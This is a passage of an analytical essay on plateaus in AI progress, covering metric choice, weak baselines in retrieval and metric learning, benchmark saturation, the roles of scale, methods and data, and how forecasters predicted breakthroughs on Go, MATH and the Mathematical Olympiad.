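In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. In addition problems, for example, an exact-match metric gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. With metrics that gave partial credit, larger models came gradually closer to the right answer, as Quanta Magazine reports. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results this way, but accepted that some real jumps could exist.

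However, people often need a result that is entirely correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one serious bug may be useless. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric should be judged by what it shows about mastery of the task as well as by its mathematical form. The exact-match score is the better guide to whether a system is useful yet, but the partial-credit score is better for identifying a plateau because it shows more clearly whether current methods are still making progress.

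Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on multiple-choice exam questions. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it gives the right option 70% and the others 10% each, the score falls to 0.12. The last two measures can improve even when the model's chosen answer stays the same. Yet all three began to improve markedly only after the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain threshold, so a smoother metric would not have revealed steady progress on these questions before that point.

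### A decade of gains in document retrieval

Published results can also give the opposite impression, of progress where there is little. The best-documented case is document retrieval, in which a program ranks the documents in a collection by relevance to a query. Researchers test their programs on collections from TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations, for which people have judged which documents are relevant. The usual score is average precision, as in PASCAL VOC, but calculated for relevant documents instead of objects and reported on a scale from 0 to 1.

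*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined retrieval results published between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that retrieval had improved overall. The same team's workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from two leading conferences. On the standard retrieval task, only a few scores, from three papers, beat the best automatic entry in the original TREC evaluation, even though later researchers had the advantage of hindsight. On one collection from the late 1990s, a free program called Terrier did better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

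The papers could all report gains because each team chose its own baseline. Suppose the best known system scores 0.30. One team adds a list of synonyms to a simple system and raises its score from 0.20 to 0.23. Another adds words from the highest-ranked documents to the query and raises the same simple system to 0.24. Both gains are real, but neither team has beaten 0.30. The gains may also overlap, because both methods find documents that use different words from the query. If the best system already finds those documents, neither method will improve it.

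The 108 papers were also hard to compare because they used 83 different test collections, many made by selecting or combining parts of the standard ones. Despite the general stagnation, scores kept improving on one web search task from TREC's 2003 evaluation.

### Neural networks and weak baselines

Ten years later, Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, complained that researchers were making the same mistake with neural networks. He tested this complaint with Yang, Lu and colleagues in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They compared usable scores from 109 papers on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles from 2004, with the scores of the original entries and of a standard keyword method. That method, RM3, adds words from the top results to the query, and they ran it with the default settings of a free toolkit.

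| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline was below the median 2004 entry | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result was below the median 2004 entry | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result was below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, which had scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009, and no later paper came close. Some of the papers were about speed or other goals, so a low score doesn't always mean that a paper failed, but this cannot explain why no paper after 2009 broke the record.

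Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to a well-tuned version of RM3. Only one, DRMM, brought a statistically significant gain. Its developers had reported an increase from 0.255 to 0.279 over their own baseline. Over the stronger RM3 baseline, the score rose from 0.303 to 0.315, a gain about half as large.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the software they used might not have implemented the neural models well. In response, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) cites a later study that reached the same conclusion with more models and completely different implementations. But the finding applies only when training data is limited. Commercial search engines had records of what millions of users clicked on, and these records had helped improve search a great deal.

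### How the retrieval plateau ended

Within months, *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval* (Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues, 2019) broke the record using Google's pretrained network BERT. BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time, and most of the articles returned by a keyword search were longer. The team therefore used BERT to score each sentence separately, then combined the scores of the best few sentences with the article's keyword score.

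The relevance judgments for news applied to whole articles and did not show which sentences were relevant, so the team trained BERT on judgments about shorter texts, namely tweets and passages from web pages. The scores on Robust04 nearly form a two-by-two table:

| | No web passages | Web passages |
|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 0.290 | 0.303 |
| Tweets | 0.344 | 0.370 |

The top left cell is the keyword system alone, without BERT. The web passages added 0.013 and the tweets added 0.053, but together they added 0.079, so each was more useful with the other.

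The exact score of 0.3697 beat the 2009 record by only 0.0011, which is too little to show that retrieval had improved. Comparing it with other neural models is more informative, because the 2009 record came from a method that combined several systems. The best neural model in the survey by Yang and colleagues had scored 0.328.

Lin, who also worked on the BERT result, withdrew his criticism in December 2019 in *The neural hype, justified!*. In a Japanese summary of the article, Keyaki (2022) writes that Lin now accepted that BERT and related models had brought large, real improvements. Keyaki adds that BERT took 100 to 1,000 times as long as a keyword search to process a query, so the better rankings also required much more computing.

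The evidence at the time justified both Lin's criticism and his retraction. Progress on retrieval from limited data did plateau for about ten years, but weak baselines hid this. Pretraining then ended the plateau, much as it did for Winograd sentences.

### Metric learning and recommendation

In retrieval, the record stayed flat while individual papers reported gains, but in metric learning the record itself appeared to rise steeply. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a search for one picture finds others of the same kind. Much of the research concerned the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls two pictures of the same kind together and pushes pictures of different kinds apart. Many later papers claimed to more than double its accuracy.

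Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, compared 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 under the same conditions. They gave every method the same network, tuned its settings without looking at the test set, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The scores below are the percentage of test pictures whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind:

| Test | Before training on this kind of picture | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best later method |
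|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The oldest method scored highest on the bird test and came within four points of the best on the other two. The conditions did hold back at least one newer method, which improved considerably when it processed more pictures at a time, but only enough to match the other methods.

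Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the apparent progress to a 2016 paper that implemented the old methods poorly. A batch of 32 pictures contains 496 pairs, and that implementation would have learned from only 16 of them. Later papers copied its low scores instead of running the old methods again. Some also used better networks than the methods they were compared with. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network that scored 48.7% on birds before any training on them, while the network behind the competing results scored 41.1%. Most papers also chose their settings on the test set, so some of the reported accuracy came from fitting that set.

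Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques in several other areas, including image generation and methods for making networks smaller. One of the best known, *Are we really making much progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), examines recommender systems, which suggest products or films. These critiques show that several fields went years without noticing weak baselines, but not how common such baselines are across AI, because researchers write critiques where they already suspect a problem.

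### Wrong answers and saturated tests

A flat curve may also have reached a ceiling that nobody has measured. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a system that answers everything correctly will usually score 95%. A system stuck at 93% may then have only two real mistakes left to fix, while one stuck at 60% still has plenty of room to improve.

Faulty scoring can lower the ceiling much further. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Akhtar and colleagues. Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test material that had leaked into training data.

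Akhtar and colleagues studied which benchmarks saturate and why. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that AI developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to cover missing types. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and whether its test questions were public.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers. Benchmarks in several languages were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were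 private, so this is weak evidence on whether secrecy helps.

Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, and recommend them for this reason. This is sensible advice, since a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. But the formula for their saturation index includes the number of questions, which accounts for part of this finding. If the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%, the index is 0.98 on a test of 100 questions and 0.82 on a test of 10,000.

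The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks also depends on how the formula accounts for benchmark size. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the ranking changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that about half of the benchmarks are saturated.

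### A checklist for flat curves

A flat curve is probably a real plateau if it passes these checks:

1. *Effort.* Capable people kept trying to raise the score.
2. *Room to improve.* The best score is well below what a perfect system would get. Experts have examined the questions that every strong system fails, since these are the most likely to have wrong answers or faulty tests.
3. *Partial credit.* Scores for individual steps, or for shorter versions of the task, are flat too.
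4. *Precision.* The test is large enough to detect progress. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so a gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.
5. *Set-up.* The harness lets systems use the abilities they have. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same ARC-AGI-3 games.
6. *Baselines.* Someone has rerun the best old methods with proper tuning and current hardware, and they do no better than the record.

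## Scale, method or data: the cases compared

The table below lists ten plateaus, counting the two in Go separately and including one in document retrieval that was hidden by weak baselines. The fifth column is the most useful for judging how much scale, method and data each contributed to ending a plateau. It shows what happened when researchers added computing power or data to the old method, either during the plateau or afterwards.

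| Case | Flat or slow period | Obstacle | What ended it | Old method, more resources | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, to 2006 | Three decades of slow progress | No formula judged positions well | Monte Carlo tree search | Traditional programs stayed at 6 kyu on 2006 hardware | Moderate: two methods on similar hardware |
| Go, 2011–2015 | About four years | Rollouts misjudged positions | Networks that predict moves and winners | Two ranks, with some refinements | Strong: ablations and varied hardware |
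| Montezuma's Revenge | About a year | No reward to learn from | Novelty bonuses, then returning before exploring | No points after 200 million frames | Strong: same algorithm with and without the bonus |
| Switchboard | Mid-2000s to 2011 | Hand-designed features and shallow models | Deep networks | Matched the first deep network with 6.5 times the data | Strong: both methods with varied data |
| PASCAL VOC | 2010–2012 | Hand-designed features | Features learned from ImageNet | Little gain from 11 times the data | Strong: old method rerun with more data |
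| Protein structure | About ten years | Contacts hidden in related sequences | Models of all pairs at once, then deep networks | Contact precision stuck near 20% as databases grew | Moderate: different proteins each round |
| Winograd sentences | 2011–2018 | Missing knowledge of the world | Pretraining on text, then new examples | Not tested | Weak: several changes at once |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020–2024 | No adaptation to new puzzles | Test-time training and reasoning models | Language models rose from 0% to 5%; blind search might have reached 50% | Moderate: a key experiment is missing |
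| miniF2F | Two years at most, 2022–2024 | Few formal proofs | Learning from checked proofs of many more problems | About six points from extra attempts | Weak: problems and computing grew together |
| Document retrieval | 2009–2019 | Little training data | Pretraining on text | Not tested | Moderate: training data varied, computing did not |

With more resources, the old methods could have passed the Switchboard plateau and scored much higher on ARC. Extra resources achieved little in both Go cases, Montezuma's Revenge, object detection and protein structure. Nobody has fully tested whether they would have helped in the other three cases.

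### The bitter lesson

The best-known account of why AI progress stalls and resumes is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from one of two general methods that can use far more computation, search or learning. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, he says, but too slowly to help within a typical research project, so researchers turn to their own knowledge for quick gains.

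Sutton writes that hand-built knowledge became a handicap in speech recognition once researchers had plenty of computing power and had found a way to use it well. He does not claim that scale alone is enough. In the two-by-two table, his claim is about a new method with new resources, and it leaves open how well the old method would have performed with the same resources.

Speech recognition and object detection fit Sutton's account well, because learned features replaced hand-designed ones in both. So does AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than its predecessors without human games. But the long plateau in Go before 2006 fits badly. Alpha-beta search was already a general method that could use more computation, but it still failed there. Sutton writes that Go programs succeeded once search was "applied effectively at scale", but making it effective required new methods, first Monte Carlo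 tree search and then learned evaluation.

AlphaFold 2 also fits Sutton's claim poorly, because its designers built in comparisons of related proteins and updates that keep distances geometrically consistent. Go-Explore's mean score on Montezuma's Revenge rose fifteenfold when its designers added simple knowledge of the game. More general systems may overtake these programs in the long run, as Sutton could reply, but he sets no time limit, so no plateau could count against his claim.

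### The case for new ideas

Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. According to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), he argues that Sutton's supposed examples of brute force depend on human ingenuity. He cites the convolutional network, whose design assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep this assumption but stresses how much other built-in knowledge they discarded.

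Montezuma's Revenge, object detection and protein contacts support Brooks's view, because doing more with the existing method helped little and changing it helped a great deal. Switchboard is harder for him to explain, because the old method, given enough data, could match the first deep network. RoBERTa's success on Winograd problems that BERT had failed to solve is also harder for him to explain, because the two networks have essentially the same architecture.

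*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) also credits computing power with half or more of all improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Each extra unit of computing power had only a tiny effect, but the amount in use had grown by 38% to 145% a year since 1990. However, the study counts the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power as part of computing's contribution, so its figures cannot show what the old algorithms would have achieved with that power. Its result for protein folding is also hard to reconcile with CASP, where free-modelling scores barely changed for a decade while computers became much faster.

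The balance might have changed over time. AlexNet's co-creator Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The table only partly supports this, because progress on ARC and formal mathematics resumed in 2024, during the scaling period, and both needed new training methods as well as more computing power.

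### Causes that need each other

Both sides may be right about different requirements for the same success. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) applies the Anna Karenina principle to computer science, meaning that a breakthrough needs several things and the lack of any one of them prevents it.

In protein contact prediction, method and data depended on each other. For years, more sequences did not improve predictions made with the old statistical methods, and the new methods barely improved predictions for proteins with few known relatives. The new method and the computing budget behind o3's ARC score also seem to have depended on each other. In document retrieval, combining two sources of training data improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains.

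But one improvement can also substitute for another. In the broadcast news experiment, learned features reduced the error rate by less when researchers trained on more speech. AlphaGo's policy and value networks together added slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. Progress on Montezuma's Revenge required little besides a better method of exploration. Dependence between causes therefore describes many of the cases better than scale or new ideas alone, but not all of them.

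### Old and new solvers on old and new computers

The cleanest two-by-two experiment comes from outside machine learning. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make its variables true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs, among other things. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. These are the average numbers of problems solved, out of 200:

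| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues compare the new solvers on the old computer with the old solvers on the new one, and conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The full table also shows a large interaction between the two. The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum.

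Part of the explanation is that developers tune solvers to the machines of their day. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved more problems than any other solver on the new computer, but fewer than the other two new solvers on the old one.

The time limit also contributes to the interaction. Suppose a problem once took 20 hours, and the new solver and the new computer each make the work ten times faster. Either improvement alone cuts the time to two hours, which still exceeds the limit and counts as a failure. Both together cut it to 12 minutes, which counts as a success. The speed gains multiply, but the number of solved problems does not rise until both improvements are in place. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make two causes look more dependent on each other than they are.

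The experiment leaves out an earlier change of method, because all six main solvers already learn from contradictions. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. Fichte and colleagues also tested uniform implementations by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. His version without learning solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, while his version with learning solved 31 and then 98. But when a program simplified the formulas first, the version without learning solved 45 on the new computer, so learning was not the only way to benefit from better hardware.

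The main weakness of Fichte and colleagues' comparison is the choice of problems and solvers. They picked a set of problems that old solvers could partly solve, and some old solvers no longer run. A different set could easily change the relative contributions measured for hardware and software.

### Averages across six fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, took a broader but less controlled approach. She gathered records from SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Where possible, she estimated how much of the improvement came from hardware and credited the rest to algorithms. She found that algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains.

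Subtracting the hardware's share works only if the two contributions add together, which they did not in the SAT experiment. Long averages can also hide plateaus and the changes of method that ended them. Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that hardware accounted for about half of this. But the programs gained about one rank every two years before Monte Carlo tree search, and then nine ranks in roughly five years.

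### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses statistics instead of experiments. Ho and colleagues gathered results for about 230 models and fitted a formula that relates a model's error at predicting text to its size, training data and date. The formula treats better algorithms as if they made the model and its dataset larger by a constant percentage each year.

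"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over the nine years from 2014, these algorithmic gains were equivalent to having 22,000 times as much compute, while actual compute grew about a million times, or about 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. In a separate calculation using Shapley values, scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

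The main weakness is that compute and algorithms improved together, so the data contain little information about what either would have done alone. No pair of models in the dataset directly shows a 22,000-fold gain. The formula also assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this assumption could distort the result. A laboratory with unusually good algorithms may decide it needs less data. The formula then underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If better laboratories use more data instead, the bias is reversed. In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate ranged from 16.5% to 93% as Whitfill varied the relationship between algorithm quality and data use from moderately positive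 to moderately negative.

Some evidence suggests that the formula underestimates the effect of data. In controlled experiments, ten times as much data removes about 57% of the error that comes from limited data, compared with only about 9% in the fitted formula. Whitfill calculates from this gap that the annual rate of algorithmic progress could be overstated about ninefold. If the whole rate were overstated by that much, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

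This correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Gundlach and colleagues also measured a 7.9-fold gain in direct experiments with very small models, where algorithmic gains should be smallest.

### A few changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which inventions the overall gain came from. They extrapolated their experiments to the compute levels of 2023, added some estimates from other research, and reached a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM:

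| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 times |

In 2020 researchers recommended putting most of any increase in a training budget into larger models, but later work found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. This correction matters little for small budgets and more for large ones, so both of the main changes depend on scale. Together they account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

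At a budget of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, algorithmic progress amounts to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring. A shortage of compute can therefore hide the value of a major invention and prolong a plateau, even when giving the old method more compute would not end it.

The obvious objection is the size of the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, extended the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also say that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs.

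### Algorithms or better data

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models learned more efficiently or learned from better text. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and that "software progress" would be a better name for it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the effects of method and data by combining public methods of building and training models with public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the newest dataset improved efficiency by a factor of 12 over the oldest, while the newest model design improved it by a factor of 3.7.

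Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. If the gains were fully independent, the combined gain would be about 44 times. But Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. This suggests that the gains overlap considerably, although noise in the test scores may account for some of the difference.

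Results from small models probably overstate the importance of data quality, since these models have little room to store anything unhelpful. The experiment also tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han think the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. A comparison at a small, fixed budget cannot measure that benefit.

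### Old ideas that were waiting

In at least five of the ten cases, the winning method used an idea that was more than ten years old. Random rollouts in Go date from 1993, and in the 1990s biologists proposed comparing related proteins. Neural networks for speech were about two decades old when they ended the Switchboard plateau. Convolutional networks, which helped end the plateaus in object detection and Go, date from the 1980s.

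Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* reports a similar pattern in six well-known advances between 1994 and 2015. The key algorithm was on average about 18 years old, while the key dataset was less than three years old. The essay suggests that a lack of data had been holding these fields back.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers replace and update datasets often, so almost any advance will use a recent one. The age of an algorithm also depends on which earlier method one counts as its origin. The essay traces DeepMind's Atari results to a learning rule from 23 years earlier, but leaves out the deep network that made the rule work on raw images.

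Hooker puts more of the blame on hardware. Deep networks need huge numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time, but ordinary processors work largely in sequence and lose time fetching data from memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, happened to suit these networks much better. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

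Faster hardware also let researchers try more ideas. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, Yann LeCun described AlexNet's method as "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited its success to a very efficient GPU program that could train the network in about a week, which allowed eight months of experiments with different settings.

However, the old ideas rarely worked in their original form. The 1993 Go program had no search tree, the early protein methods could not separate direct from indirect contacts, and the early speech networks had too few layers. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy took LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, kept its size and modernised its training. The error rate fell by 60%, so the original network had been limited by its training methods as well as by slow computers.

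Researchers' choices may also have caused some of the delay. Hooker cites work that used GPUs for neural networks as early as 2004, eight years before AlexNet. For part of that time no labelled collection as large as ImageNet existed, but most vision researchers were also working on other methods. Progress on Winograd sentences and document retrieval, by contrast, had to wait for pretrained language networks, which researchers applied to both tasks within a year or so of the networks' appearance.

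### Plateaus that have not ended

All ten plateaus in the table ended, which makes every explanation of progress look more powerful than it is. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a less selective sample of more than 100 families of algorithms from across computer science. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware, according to Ho and colleagues' summary, but many others stagnated.

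Grace's SAT data show how much the choice of problems can affect measured progress within one field. Solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year in competitions, but significantly faster in retrospective surveys that used problems chosen after the fact.

The ideas that ended plateaus were also a selected group, because they had to run well on the available hardware. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design meant to help programs recognise rotated objects and how parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. So researchers may have passed over some good ideas because they could not test them at scale.

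The clearest candidates for an ongoing plateau are two of the areas where CASP predictions are weak, RNA structures and antibodies attached to their targets. The 2026 round is the next test of both. NetHack is a weaker candidate. Researchers were still testing agents on it in 2026, which suggests that it is unsolved, but scores may still be rising.

RNA researchers already have the methods and hardware that worked for proteins, but far fewer known structures to learn from. If RNA prediction stays flat for a long time, that would suggest that methods and hardware can't make up for the missing examples, and data would deserve more of the credit for the success with proteins. If a new method succeeds with the existing structures, the shortage of data was less of an obstacle than it seemed. We would learn more about the role of data from either result than from another plateau that ended when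 methods, hardware and data all improved at once.

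## Whether anyone saw the breaks coming

For several of these tasks, people recorded forecasts before progress resumed. Most of them expected AI to take longer to succeed than it did, often understandably, because past progress had been slow and in some cases nobody had yet published the method that would end the plateau.

### Ten more years for Go

In 2014 a reporter asked Rémi Coulom, whose Go program Crazy Stone was one of the strongest at the time, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. He guessed ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Less than two years later, on 27 January 2016, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

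Coulom's estimate of ten years was a fair reading of the trend. In AlphaGo's rating tests, Fan was 979 points above Crazy Stone, or a little over four amateur ranks. Programs had taken more than four years to gain their last two ranks, so at that pace they would have needed about nine years to reach his level, and longer to reach Lee Sedol's. Coulom also made his estimate before anyone had published the strong move-predicting networks of late 2014. In July of that year, *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) still presented randomness, the basis of Monte Carlo search, as the way programs might finally master the game.

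Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made a similar ten-year forecast in 2007. His timing was almost exactly right, but the breakthrough didn't come from brute-force search on faster chips, as he had expected.

### Why larger models looked hopeless on MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a short answer that a program can check. The best model in the paper scored 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

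Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would probably need new algorithms. We can roughly reproduce their estimate from two of their results. A model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases.

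The trend in size was fairly accurate for larger models. The same line gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, which was that large, scored 8.8%. But Google then raised PaLM's score to 50.3% without making it larger. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued training PaLM on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, and named the result Minerva. They also had Minerva solve each problem many times and took its most common answer. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 20 of 64 attempts agree on the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than eight times, the right answer is chosen even though most attempts failed.

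| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The extrapolation by Hendrycks and colleagues changed only the size of the model and held fixed the training text, the way the model wrote its answers and the number of attempts. Changing the text alone let the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7 points without the mathematical training and almost 20 with it, so the slope of the line also depended on the training text.

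Their own paper contained one clue, in that extra training on mathematics exercises had brought a small model level with one 130 times larger. Another result was misleading. Their 2021 models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, but the technique became useful a year later with better models, and Minerva wrote out its steps every time.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger models alone would not be enough. But what was missing turned out to be fairly simple, and Google added it within about fifteen months.

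### Forecasters on MATH

In August and September 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best MATH score for each of the next four summers. They expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH and commissioned the contest, was surprised that their forecasts were so high. The actual record was 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% a year later. It had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to the forecasting-site question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

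*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) points out that Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best published score was still about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters had predicted a smooth rise, but the best score stayed flat for over a year and then jumped past 50%.

The published record was also out of date. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, it scored 19.1%. Anyone who had run that test earlier would have known that the curve was flat partly because nobody had reported better results.

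The forecasters gave ranges as well as single numbers, and 50.3% was far out in the tail. The contest's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which explains some of the error. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that faced no such limit, and it put only about a one-in-four chance on a score above 50.3% by 2026. On a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering, however, progress was somewhat slower than the contest's forecasters had expected.

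Forecasts improved once scores had started to rise. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the following summer's result, which landed close to the middle of his range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction on general topics, at first overlooked Minerva in a separate 2022 tournament. Although the MATH record already stood at 50%, they gave only a 5% chance that it would exceed 55% in 2024.

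Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a larger test, scoring 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the record had been 2% until OpenAI's o3 reached 24% in December 2024. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. The forecasters mostly expected rapid AI progress, so they may have been better prepared for a fast year than for a slow one.

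### Olympiad gold by 2025

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about the future of AI, gave odds on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters similar questions.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
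| Christiano | Under 8% |
| Domain experts | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | Over 16% |

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as students and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

Christiano had agreed in advance, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, how to score the bet. The winner's credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky earned log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. On the same scale, the experts beat the superforecasters by almost two bits.

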